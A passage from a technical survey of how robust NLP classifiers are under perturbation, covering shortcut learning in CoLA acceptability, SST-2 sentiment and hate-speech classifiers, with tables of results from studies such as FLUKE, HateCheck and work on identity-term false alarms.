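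Only RoBERTa-base was biased towards grammar with any consistency, and it still used the surface cue much of the time. The other models were clearly biased towards surface cues. *Mini Minds* (2023) tested small language models on 11 of the tasks and also found that most did well on the controls but worse when the training data were ambiguous.

BERT's pre-training text contains about 3.3 billion words and punctuation marks, more than that of the models that tended to rely on surface cues but less than that of RoBERTa, which tended to rely on grammar. BERT may not share RoBERTa's tendency, and most of the perturbation results for CoLA come from BERT.

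A few counterexamples in training could lead a model to favour grammar over surface cues. The researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. Models pre-trained on 1 billion words began to favour grammar between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pre-trained on 10 or 100 million words between 0.3% and 1%. Models pre-trained on 1 million words never fully switched to grammar. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences to switch.

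CoLA probably contains many counterexamples of this kind. For example, its compilers turned a linguist's "Betsy buttered (*at) the toast" into two sentences, an acceptable one without "at" and an unacceptable one with it. The two share nearly all their words, so most surface cues would predict the same label for both, and training would penalise a classifier for relying on them. In MSGS, the cue predicted the correct label for at least 99% of the training sentences, so classifiers trained on CoLA are likely to have a weaker preference for surface cues than the MSGS results suggest.

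The type of cue also mattered. Most models used grammar and ignored sentence length, even without counterexamples, which makes it less likely that CoLA classifiers rely on length. They strongly preferred title case to grammatical features, so capital letters would be a better cue to look for in CoLA. However, none of the MSGS tasks involves judging whether a sentence is acceptable, and a preference for "-ing" verbs over the position of "the" may not carry over to that judgment.

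### Which words a classifier combines

Another approach is to look for grammatical structure inside a CoLA classifier. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) measured how strongly pairs of words jointly affected the output of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. It compared these interactions with a dependency parse, which links each word to its parent, the word it depends on. In "The old ferry crosses the lake", the parent of "old" is "ferry".

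For each word, they ranked its interactions with the other words and recorded the parent's rank. A score of 1 means the parent always had the strongest interaction, and random rankings score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.757. It replaced both words with a padding symbol and recorded how much the output changed, so two words that matter separately can also appear to interact strongly. A method that isolates the joint effect did almost as well, at 0.746.

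These scores suggest that the classifier combines words partly along grammatical lines, but beating a random ranking is weak evidence. A word's parent is often right next to it, so a classifier that only combined neighbouring words might also score above 0.5. The scores also depended on what replaced the pair. When the researchers used words sampled from a large collection of books, the padding method's score fell to about 0.5.

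How closely the interactions matched the parse correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's prediction of acceptability. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that the structure they extracted only partly drives the model's understanding of a sentence. They left out sentences of more than 14 words and those with words that RoBERTa splits into pieces, which removed about 40% of the validation set.

### How earlier sentences change the judgment

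Language models can also judge acceptability without fine-tuning. The usual test is a minimal pair, two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. The model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) put other sentences in front of such pairs, testing GPT-2 and five models from Meta's OPT family on two collections, BLiMP and SyntaxGym.

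Unrelated text from Wikipedia had almost no effect on accuracy, even when it was long. Acceptable sentences that tested the same grammatical rule as the pair raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, while unacceptable sentences that broke the same rule lowered it drastically. More than 700 tokens of these unacceptable sentences reduced the largest OPT model's accuracy by over 70 points, to far below chance. Sentences that broke other rules reduced it by at most about 20 points.

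Shared words and similar dependency structures didn't explain these shifts, so the models must have represented something fairly specific about the rule each sentence broke. That is evidence that they track syntax. But the same models came to prefer ungrammatical sentences after seeing enough of them, which shows that their preference for correct grammar is easy to override. CoLA classifiers judge one sentence at a time and don't face this problem directly. This reversal still suggests that a model can represent grammar without basing its answer on it, and GPT-2 is one of the models that Neerudu and colleagues fine-tuned on CoLA.

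### Disputed labels and newer datasets

Classifiers may also have overfitted to mistakes in CoLA's labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used three large language models to relabel 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their combined labels differed from the published ones for 25% of the sentences. The researchers then trained three simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using the original labels. On the disputed sentences, a classifier with a single feature did best, followed by one with 128 features and then ordinary logistic regression.

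A likely explanation is that the more flexible classifiers had learned to reproduce some of the doubtful labels. But the linguistics students disagreed with only 13% of the labels in their own sample, so much of the 25% may be the language models' mistakes. The more flexible classifiers were also not fine-tuned. Fine-tuned classifiers have far more parameters to adjust and could fit doubtful labels even more closely.

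A classifier could also learn plausibility instead of grammar, because ordinary text contains few sentences that are grammatical but absurd. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tests for this with a grammaticality probe, a classifier that takes a model's internal representations as input. It evaluates the probe on grammar datasets (CoLA, BLiMP, SyntaxGym and datasets in six other languages) and on sentences that differ in plausibility. A probe that responds mainly to syntax should do well on the grammar datasets and badly on the plausibility ones. The same test would work for fine-tuned CoLA classifiers.

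Researchers have also built acceptability datasets for more languages. *QFrCoLA* (2025) introduces one for Quebec French. It also tests models on the English, Russian and Japanese corpora, using sentences from unfamiliar publications because the labels of the ordinary test sets are not public. Its scores for those languages therefore measure how well models transfer to new sources. *DaLA* (2025) bases its Danish test on errors that people make in real life, which should make it more relevant to a company filtering text than linguists' examples are.

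The Luxembourgish dataset in *LTZGLUE* bears most directly on perturbation tests. Plum, Körner and colleagues (2026) took sentences from a dictionary and damaged them in one of four ways: changing the form of a verb, changing the ending of an adjective, deleting two or three random words, or misspelling one word. They labelled every damaged sentence unacceptable, whereas robustness tests on CoLA keep a sentence's original label after perturbing it.

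By the Luxembourgish standard, BERT's large loss on misspelled CoLA sentences would not indicate brittleness. The best evidence of overfitting is therefore the drop on sentences from unfamiliar publications, where the classifiers still kept about three quarters of their score. The results on word order and reflexive pronouns are better explained by the classifiers having learned some grammar, though unevenly. Overfitting probably makes CoLA classifiers less reliable on clean sentences from new sources, but there is little evidence that it causes most of their large losses on perturbed ones.

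## What keeps sentiment classifiers stable and where they fail

Film reviews tend to express their sentiment more than once. Someone who loved a film may call it warm, witty and moving in a single sentence, and any one of those words would show that the review is positive. If a typo spoils one of them, two are left. This redundancy largely explains why BERT kept 95% of its SST-2 accuracy without verbs, and why most reviews have low block sensitivity, meaning few separate places where an edit could reverse the label. But redundancy can also keep a classifier's prediction the same when it should change.

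### A classifier that adds up words

The simplest sentiment classifier gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. It labels the text positive if the total is above zero and negative if it is below. To see how different edits affect the result, suppose "witty" and "moving" count +2 each, "warm" +1, "dull" −2 and "not" −1, while all other words, including misspelled ones, count 0.

| Text | Correct answer | Total | Classifier's answer |
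|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, witty, moving film | Positive | +5 | Positive |
| A warm, witty, moving | Positive | +5 | Positive |
| A warm, wtity, moving film | Positive | +3 | Positive |
| Not a warm, witty, moving film | Negative | +4 | Positive |
| A dull film | Negative | −2 | Negative |
| A dlul film | Negative | 0 | A guess |
| Not a dull film | Positive | −3 | Negative |

Deleting the noun from the warm review leaves the classifier's total unchanged. Misspelling "witty" lowers the total, but not enough to change the predicted label. Inserting "not" makes the correct label negative, but the classifier still predicts positive because its total only drops from +5 to +4. A robustness test that kept the original labels would count all three predictions as correct.

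The dull review has only one opinion word, so a single typo can remove the classifier's only evidence of sentiment. At the misspelling rate Neerudu and colleagues used, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of being damaged. If a review has three opinion words of that length, the chance that all three are damaged is 0.41³, or about 7%. A real classifier should do better because it can read some misspelled words. Still, the calculation suggests why misspelling hurt the sentiment classifier more than any other change Neerudu and colleagues tested. Heavy misspelling can damage every opinion word in a review, whereas deleting the nouns or verbs leaves the adjectives intact.

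No single weight for "not" would solve the problem with negation. The weight would have to be below −5 to get "Not a warm, witty, moving film" right, and above +2 to get "Not a dull film" right. The classifier therefore has to look at "not" together with the words it applies to. A transformer can do this, but it only needs to learn to if doing so improves its predictions on the training examples.

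Word order adds fairly little accuracy on SST-2. Sinha and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model without word positions, which makes it similar to a word-count classifier, and it still classified 83% of reviews correctly, about 11 points below the normal model. But the normal model makes only about a third as many mistakes, so word order must help it somewhat.

### Small edits and unfamiliar reviews

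The additive picture predicts that a fine-tuned classifier will usually keep its answer after one small edit. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, tested this on two BERT checkpoints from the same SST-2 fine-tuning run. They made up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 reviews by replacing words with others that occur in similar contexts, as measured by Word2Vec vectors. The checkpoints scored 97.2% and 96.6%. When the researchers instead tried every single-letter replacement in every review, the scores fell slightly, to 94.6% and 93.8%.

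The paper describes these scores as the percentage of altered reviews that the classifier still gets right. But 97% is higher than BERT's usual accuracy on unaltered reviews, about 93%, so the scores may really measure how often the classifier keeps its original answer. If so, the word-replacement scores are harder to interpret, because a replacement could reverse a review's sentiment. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and can have similar vectors. Levy and colleagues don't report having people check the variants, so some of the 97% may be cases where the classifier should have changed its answer. The typo scores are more reliable, since one wrong letter seldom turns praise into criticism.

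Sentiment classifiers also work well on reviews from new sources. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected pairs of datasets that researchers had used in 177 papers to train a model on one source and test it on another. They fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to about 13 billion parameters, on the training sets. In 14 of the pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on its own test set and lost no more than three points on the unfamiliar one. They conclude that sentiment classification and natural language inference leave less room for progress on unfamiliar data than other tasks do. BERT's small loss on unfamiliar reviews in GLUE-X is consistent with this.

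Gupta and colleagues also used challenge sets, which are test items written to make models fail. The best models scored 95.7% and 94.5% on contrast sets and a similar collection, both made up of film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. These scores were within about two points of the models' ordinary accuracy. The best models for inference, paraphrase and reading comprehension still performed poorly on many of their challenge sets. These figures describe the best of up to 19 models on each set, so a typical classifier may do considerably worse.

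### Tests that expect the answer to change

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier can handle the basics of its task. Gupta and colleagues checked this with CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020 and modelled on unit tests in software engineering. Minimum functionality tests check whether the model gets very simple examples right. Invariance tests check that its answer stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, and directional expectation tests check that it changes as expected after an edit that should.

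All the models that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned to detect duplicate questions scored above 89% on the standard test set, but one averaged 51% on the 53 CheckList tests for that task. No model reached 95% on even half of those tests, and on seven of them no model scored above 60%. Reading-comprehension models showed a similar mismatch between standard and CheckList results.

They didn't run CheckList on sentiment, so their results don't show whether accurate sentiment classifiers fail such tests too. The distinction between types of test is still useful here. Deleting words, shuffling them and adding typos while keeping the original labels are in effect invariance tests. The additive classifier would pass most of them, but it would fail a directional test with "not".

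### Negation and added opinion words

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) ran tests of both kinds on SST-2 in *FLUKE*. They had GPT-4o make 17 types of small edit to reviews, ranging from typos to a translation into Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and discarded versions that changed more than intended. Crowd workers then checked that each remaining edit did what it was supposed to do and left the text fluent.

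In a further round of annotation, workers who hadn't seen the original labels judged whether each edited review was positive, negative or neutral. The researchers removed the neutral reviews and scored the models against the new labels. Relabelling matters most for negation, which changed the correct label in 53% of the reviews. Negation doesn't always change the label, because the edits included partial negations such as "seldom" and double negations such as "not unafraid".

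About 100 reviews of each type survived. Otmakhova and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on them, along with five large language models that received instructions but no examples. Their score, which they call unrobustness, is

$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i - o_i|$$

Here $N$ is the number of reviews, $o_i$ is 1 if the model classifies the original review $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_i$ is the same for the edited version. If the edits make a model newly wrong on 15 reviews in 100 and newly right on 5, its U is 20, although its accuracy has fallen by only 10 points. The researchers count the gains because a model that becomes right only after a rewording still depends too much on the wording.

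| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | Five large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 22.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 15.6–17.7 |
| Added opinion word | 19.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 10.0–16.0 |
| Singlish | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 2.9–6.9 |
| Active to passive | 9.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 3.0–10.0 |
| Casual style | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 2.0–7.0 |
| Synonyms and related words | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0–5.0 |
| Typo | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–6.0 |
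| Punctuation | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0–3.0 |

Each row has so few reviews that most of the differences between models could be chance. The difference between types of edit is more dependable, since BERT's confidence intervals for negation (16 to 32) and typos (2 to 10) don't overlap. The typo result also agrees fairly well with that of Levy and colleagues, who found that about 5% of single-letter changes did harm.

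Negation is the hardest test for every model except Llama 3.1, which does very slightly worse with added opinion words. Even so, BERT clearly does more than add up words. A classifier that ignored negation would keep its old answers, so its U would be 53, the percentage of reviews whose correct answer changed. BERT's U is 22.9, so it missed at most 43% of those changes (22.9 divided by 53). Some of its failures are probably the opposite mistake, where BERT reversed its answer because of a "not" that left the overall opinion intact.

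Some of these failures may be due to doubtful labels rather than the models. The five large models differ greatly in design and ability, yet they are all within about two points of each other on negation, possibly because they fail on the same doubtful labels. Negated praise is often vague. The workers' instructions included "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as an example of this, which workers were told to label negative. Krippendorff's alpha for the workers' agreement on negated reviews was only 0.54. If disputed labels account for most of the large models' failures, the fine-tuned classifiers' real weakness with negation is nearer 5 or 10 points than 20 or 25.

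The researchers also warned GPT-5 that the text had been modified to contain a negation. Its score on the negated reviews didn't change, as one would expect if the labels were part of the problem. These large models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Added opinion words cause the next most failures. One such edit changes "She turns her down" to "She coldly turns her down". In a review, that sentence might describe the plot, in which case "coldly" describes a character rather than the film. A classifier that adds up words would still treat it as criticism of the film. Otmakhova and colleagues report how often negation changed the correct label, but not how often added opinion words did. If the correct labels mostly stayed the same, these failures are brittleness in the ordinary sense, and they happen in a task where classifiers usually look stable. Deletion tests can't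 reveal this weakness because they only remove opinion words.

Text length could explain much of why the best models handle edited reviews so well in one study while every model struggles with negation in the other. SST-2 reviews are single sentences, and the edit adds one negation. Gupta and colleagues' challenge sets come from IMDb, where reviews typically run to several paragraphs. Reversing the verdict of a long review usually means rewriting several opinions, which changes enough words for even an additive classifier to detect the reversal. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by counting how many opinion words the editors replaced.

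### What fine-tuning does to syntax

A classifier needs some knowledge of sentence structure to work out what a "not" applies to. BERT learns some of this in pre-training, and fine-tuning on sentiment seems to erode it. La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, tested this with a probe, a separate network that tries to reconstruct a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's internal vectors. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 until long after it had overfitted. During training, they recorded how many of the links between words the probe recovered and how often it got the distance between two words in the tree right.

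Both scores declined as fine-tuning went on, but neither collapsed, even after many rounds of overfitting. La Malfa and colleagues' own results are therefore milder than their warning that accuracy on the sentiment task can hide a collapse of syntax.

This is roughly what one would expect from a task that depends so little on word order. If a model can classify most reviews from their vocabulary, it gains little accuracy by keeping information in its vectors about which word depends on which. The experiment didn't test for errors on negation, so it doesn't show whether losing this information causes them. It also didn't include BERT fine-tuned on CoLA. If acceptability training preserved syntax better than sentiment training, that would be good evidence that the two kinds of classifier come to rely on different information.

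It is also unclear how much the probe measures syntax. In another experiment, with models that hadn't been fine-tuned, La Malfa and colleagues replaced up to two words in a sentence with synonyms chosen to leave its structure largely intact, and kept the most damaging of several attempts. The probe's accuracy at finding the root of the tree, usually the main verb, fell by 50 percentage points with vectors from BERT's last layer and by 44 points with GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. On the original sentences, the GloVe probe did nearly as well as the BERT one. A probe can apparently guess much of a sentence's structure from the words alone, so part of the decline during fine-tuning could reflect a change in how BERT represents individual words.

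### Are opinion words surface cues?

The evidence so far suggests that sentiment classifiers depend heavily on opinion words. This reliance is a strength only if those words are task-relevant features rather than surface cues.

There is a strong case for calling opinion words task-relevant. The task is to find out whether the writer liked the film, and writers say so mainly with words like "dreadful" and "thrilling", which human readers also rely on. The connection is even closer in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where some of the labelled phrases are single words, so a training example may contain nothing but "dreadful". On this view, a classifier that stays stable because "dreadful" survives a perturbation is stable for the right reason.

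One argument for calling opinion words surface cues is that they don't determine the label of the sentence they appear in. "Dreadful" can describe a villain, report what other critics thought, or come after "far from". A model that ignores word order misclassifies about 17% of reviews, and many of those presumably contain opinion words whose usual sentiment differs from that of the sentence. On this view, the association between "dreadful" and a negative label is like any other correlation in a dataset. It usually holds, and a classifier can exploit it without understanding the sentence, but it fails when someone adds a negation or an irrelevant adverb.

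Both arguments are partly right, because whether "dreadful" is a surface cue or a task-relevant feature depends largely on how the classifier uses it. The word is a reason to answer "negative" in "The film is dreadful" but not in "The dreadful villain is a joy to watch". A classifier that gives it the same weight in both sentences is treating it as a surface cue, even though it will be right about the first, while one that takes into account what the word describes is using a task-relevant feature. Typos elsewhere in the sentence will rarely show which kind of classifier is being tested, since both kinds keep their answers as long as "dreadful" is legible.

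BERT probably does more than count opinion words. When a negation reverses a review's sentiment, BERT changes its answer at least 57% of the time, which a pure word counter could not do reliably. But adding one opinion word can change whether it is right about nearly a fifth of reviews, which is hard to explain unless it often counts such words without checking what they refer to.

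## What keeps hate-speech classifiers stable and where they fail

Many hateful posts contain a word, such as a slur, that is nearly enough on its own to identify them as hateful. Film reviews can still be classified after damage mostly because they repeat their opinion, whereas these posts only need the abusive word to remain intact. A classifier that has learned such words should therefore cope with typos and missing words elsewhere in the post. It is also likely to flag harmless posts that contain those words and miss hateful posts that don't, mistakes that noise tests rarely reveal.

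### Adding noise to hateful tweets

*Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (Abusaqer and Saquer, 2026) tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa on 3,000 tweets with six kinds of noise. The classifier's F1 on the clean tweets was 97.5%. It had five classes of about equal size, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The last column of the table gives R, the share of the classifier's advantage over guessing that remains under the heaviest noise.

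| Noise | F1, lightest level | F1, heaviest level | R, heaviest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang | 97.5% (10% of words) | 97.5% (30%) | 1.00 |
| Abbreviations | 97.1% (10% of words) | 96.8% (30%) | 0.99 |
| Delete words | 94.2% (10% of words) | 87.1% (30%) | 0.86 |
| Insert characters | 93.4% (5% of characters) | 81.2% (15%) | 0.79 |
| Replace characters | 92.3% (5% of characters) | 79.0% (15%) | 0.77 |
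| Delete characters | 92.6% (5% of characters) | 76.2% (15%) | 0.73 |

Abbreviations lowered F1 by only 0.65 points, or 19 extra mistakes in 3,000 tweets. But the noise program probably changed far fewer than the stated 30% of words. The scores for 20% and 30% abbreviation are identical, and so are all three slang scores, so the program may have run out of words it could replace.

The deletions and character noise are more informative, and they rank roughly as one would expect if a few words determine the label. If the label depends on one six-letter word, deleting 30% of the words at random leaves that word in place 70% of the time. Character noise at 15% leaves it intact only 38% of the time (0.85⁶), if the rate applies to each letter separately. The classifier did much better than 38%, so it must recognize some damaged words or use other clues.

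With 10% of characters replaced, this classifier kept 86% of its advantage over guessing, while BERT kept 66% on film reviews at the same nominal rate. The two experiments used different models and texts, so the gap may not mean that the tweets are easier to classify under noise.

A bigger problem with using this study as evidence about hate speech is that Abusaqer and Saquer removed all the harmless tweets beforehand. Their classifier sorted hateful tweets by whether they targeted age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else, and was never tested on telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. The five classes have quite different vocabularies, so the classifier could have done well by recognising topics. The noise test's sample of 3,000 tweets may also have included some from the training data, because accuracy before noise was added was 97.5%, compared with 95.0% in cross-validation,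 where each tweet is scored by a classifier that didn't train on it. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference in a sample of this size.

In *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) replaced the Danish letters æ, ø and å with ae, oe and aa in Facebook and Reddit comments. This milder spelling change also generally lowered the scores of models that detect offensive language, even though it follows a fixed rule and leaves every word in place.

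### How much of the label comes from abusive words

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, used a list of abusive words to measure how often abusive posts in six datasets contain an openly abusive word. They merged all kinds of abuse into one class, then trained and tested FastText, a simple classifier that averages word vectors, on each dataset. The table names each dataset after the competition or first author that produced it.

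| Dataset | Abusive posts with a listed word | FastText, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 76.9% | 88.2% |
| Founta | 75.9% | 87.3% |
| Razavi | 64.7% | 83.3% |
| Warner | 51.3% | 71.8% |
| Waseem | 44.4% | 80.5% |
| Kumar | 32.7% | 70.4% |

Except for Waseem, the datasets with more openly abusive words are easier to classify, as expected if the classifier learns mainly from those words. The word list is incomplete, so the true shares are higher, but Wiegand and colleagues concluded from a manual check that the ranking would hardly change.

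Whether reliance on abusive words is a fault depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Under the OLID guidelines, which the Danish dataset also follows, any post containing profanity is offensive. A classifier that reacts to a swear word is therefore applying the definition, and its stability under noise is legitimate. Hate speech must also attack a protected group, so a hate-speech classifier that reacted the same way would be using a shortcut.

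A slur comes closer to meeting the definition of hate speech, since it is both an insult and a reference to a group, but it has the same double role as "dreadful" in a film review. It is a task-relevant feature when the writer uses it to attack someone, but only a surface cue when members of the group use it among themselves or a victim repeats it in a complaint.

Researchers who look for accidental cues usually exempt slurs. Sap and colleagues had found that hate-speech classifiers tend to give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American English. Following that finding, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) examined a classifier trained on 25,000 tweets. It set aside every word on a hate-speech list, because these indicate toxicity, and looked at which other features had influenced the classifier's errors. The most influential included full stops,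 @ signs and the word "you". This is a sensible way to find accidental cues, but it can't find cases where a listed word misled the classifier.

Relying on known words also fails when the vocabulary is incomplete. In *A microservices-based endpoint monitoring platform with predictive NLP models* (2026), the hate-speech models missed some lesser-known offensive terms. They also flagged some sentences written entirely in capitals, even when they expressed praise.

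### Names of groups

Words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "woman" are not insults, but they appear often in hateful posts because hate speech needs a target. Researchers call them identity terms. One way to measure how strongly a word goes with a label is pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(t,c)=\log_2\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}=\log_2\frac{p(c\mid t)}{p(c)}$$

where $t$ is the word and $c$ the class. It is 0 if the word makes no difference to the probability of the class. Wiegand and colleagues report that almost 80% of the mentions of "Jew" in the Warner dataset are in abusive posts, while only 14.3% of all its posts are abusive. Treating each mention as one post gives a PMI of about log₂(0.80/0.143), or 2.5, so the word makes abuse between five and six times as likely.

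Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, used PMI to find the words that best predict hate speech on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Two annotators then sorted the top 200 words and word fragments into four groups:

| | Refers to a minority | Doesn't refer to a minority |
|---|---|---|
| "Authentic": may itself convey hate | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | Swear words, "kill", "idiots" |
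| "Spurious": shouldn't predict hate | "muslim", "women", "jews" | "people", "country", "RT" |

Researchers fine-tuned BERT on each platform's posts and measured how often it flagged harmless posts containing an identity term (the false-alarm rate). One post it wrongly flagged was "what have jews done to you?", which reads more like a reply to an antisemite than an attack on Jews. They then retrained it with every identity term on their list replaced by the same meaningless symbol.

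| Training posts → test posts | False alarms, before → after | Macro-F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit → Reddit | 11.3% → 7.5% | 75.8% → 76.4% |
| Twitter → Twitter | 11.0% → 5.4% | 68.8% → 66.7% |
| Gab → Gab | 31.4% → 13.6% | 71.3% → 69.7% |
| Stormfront → Stormfront | 15.7% → 9.9% | 78.3% → 76.4% |
| Twitter → Stormfront | 40.2% → 11.6% | 67.7% → 63.1% |

False alarms fell in every pairing of platforms, including those not in the table, and in some by about two thirds. F1 also fell slightly in most pairings. Ramponi and Tonelli take the lower F1 to be the real performance of a fairer classifier that can no longer rely on a misleading cue. That is probably part of the explanation, but under their own definition, a post is hate speech only if it targets a protected group or someone for belonging to one, so the name of a group is relevant evidence. "Those people are vermin" is harder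 to classify without knowing who "those people" are. Identity terms have the same double role as slurs, but are much weaker evidence by themselves.

Masking words from the other "spurious" group, such as "people" and "RT", gave mixed results. Those words may matter less, or other words may carry the same information.

Rarity makes false alarms more expensive. The best F1 that Adl Zarabi and colleagues obtained in Danish was 0.84 when half of the test comments were offensive. At the natural rate of about 13%, it was 0.70 for models trained on balanced data and 0.62 for those trained on the natural mix. A drop of this size doesn't require a worse classifier. Imagine one that always catches 80% of offensive posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

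| Offensive posts per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 0.84 |
| 130 | 104 | 87 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 20 | 98 | 0.28 |

The last row is close to real conditions, since Adl Zarabi and colleagues cite an estimate that 2–3% of Twitter posts on a representative day are hateful. At that rate, five out of six flagged posts would not be hateful. If many of those posts mention a minority, the filter will mostly silence people for talking about that minority or belonging to it.

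### Football and other accidents of sampling

Scores on the Waseem dataset in the FastText comparison were higher than its low share of abusive words would predict. Wiegand and colleagues traced this to how the dataset's creators found the tweets. Because abuse is rare, the creators searched for terms likely to find it, and collected many sexist tweets about female football commentators. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the ten words with the highest PMI in the dataset. In the Founta dataset, which is closer to a random sample of Twitter, the top ten are nearly all swear words, slurs and insults.

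To see what a classifier learns from this, Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on the Waseem data and gave it 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were, so at least 13 out of 14 flagged tweets were false positives. Removing 25 such topic words from the dataset lowered macro-F1 from 80.5% to 74.7%, and they warn that other misleading words probably remain.

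Two people wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the collection, and one person wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can therefore also score well by recognising these people's favourite topics and phrases.

These failures show up when a classifier is tested on a different dataset. A FastText classifier trained on the Waseem data scored between 53% and 62% on five other datasets. Classifiers trained on Kaggle or Founta, where abuse is mostly explicit, scored about 85% on each other's data. Words that are abusive everywhere transfer well, but words like "football" that are associated with abuse only in a particular dataset don't.

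The Waseem classifier could look stable in a noise test while relying on the word "football", which has nothing to do with abuse. Shuffling leaves the word in the text, and random deletion removes it no more often than it removes a slur. This is the clearest evidence in the hate-speech literature that a classifier can be stable without using task-relevant features, although it comes from a simple classifier and an unusually skewed dataset. BERT can use more context, but training on the Waseem data would not penalise it for using the same cue.

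### Quotation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Functional tests check for such mistakes directly. HateCheck, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2021, has 29 of these tests for English, chosen after a review of earlier research and interviews with people from civil society groups. Each test contains short test cases for one ability, and annotators confirmed the labels. Some tests contain different kinds of hate, such as hate expressed with slurs or profanity. Others contain harmless posts that share vocabulary with hateful ones.

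Hate-speech classifiers can fail on counter-speech that repeats hateful language to condemn it. "People from that country are vermin" is hateful, but "Anyone who says people from that country are vermin should be ashamed" is a protest against hate. Because the second sentence contains every word of the first, a classifier that adds up abusive words will flag both, and its answers will be equally stable under typos. Flagging the protest is the same kind of mistake as a sentiment classifier ignoring "not" in a film review.

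In 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested transformers close to the state of the art and two commercial systems, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. Those results may not hold for current models. The lasting contribution is the contrast between tests, such as those for hateful and harmless uses of slurs. A filter that flags every slur will pass the first test and fail the second, but a single accuracy score would average the two results.

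*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests for each except Mandarin, which has 25. It keeps the tests for counter-speech that quotes or refers to hate, but drops those for reclaimed slurs and for slurs that also have a harmless meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A classifier can therefore score well on it and still misclassify reclaimed slurs, which matters a great deal to the people who use them.

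Training on the test cases is not a very effective remedy. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) found that what classifiers learned from HateCheck carried over mostly to other tests of the same class. They also found that performance on ordinary hate-speech data fell, and concluded that the classifiers had overfitted to HateCheck. So a classifier can learn to handle the suite's short quotations without learning how quotation changes meaning in general.

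### Hate without abusive words

Wiegand and colleagues give the example of a tweet whose writer claims never to have had an intelligent conversation with a woman. None of its words is abusive, so a classifier that depends on abusive words has no evidence that the tweet is abusive. *Implicitly abusive language* argues that existing datasets make this kind of abuse hard to learn, and proposes dividing it into subtypes for researchers to study separately.

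The problem persists in recent models. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) trained six classifiers on several datasets, including one focused on implicit hate. The largest classifier was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. The simplest was Delta TF-IDF, which weights words by how well they separate the classes. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

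| Classifier | Implicit hate | Stormfront | Gab and Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta TF-IDF | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| DistilBERT | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| RoBERTa | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

On Gab and Reddit, weighting words works almost as well as using a large language model, and better than using Gemma, so the words evidently contain most of the information a classifier needs there. On the implicit dataset, every model scores below 0.50.

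These low scores may exaggerate the difficulty. Nge and colleagues count 8,188 implicitly hateful tweets among 34,183. If those make up the whole hateful class, a classifier that always answers "not hateful" would be right 76% of the time and have a macro-F1 of 0.43. Gpt-oss-20b was right 75.7% of the time, so it had learned very little useful. Delta TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.31, which means it usually ranked non-hateful tweets as more hateful than hateful ones. A model that has learned nothing should score about 0.5, so something may be wrong with the labels or with how the researchers divided the data.

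Giving the rarer class more weight in training raised gpt-oss-20b's macro-F1 to 0.57 but lowered its accuracy by six points. Much larger models may well recognise more implicit hate, but they don't necessarily avoid the opposite mistake. Adl Zarabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which large language models reacted too strongly to mentions of groups and often called harmless statements hateful.

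### One measure for topic, sentiment and hate speech

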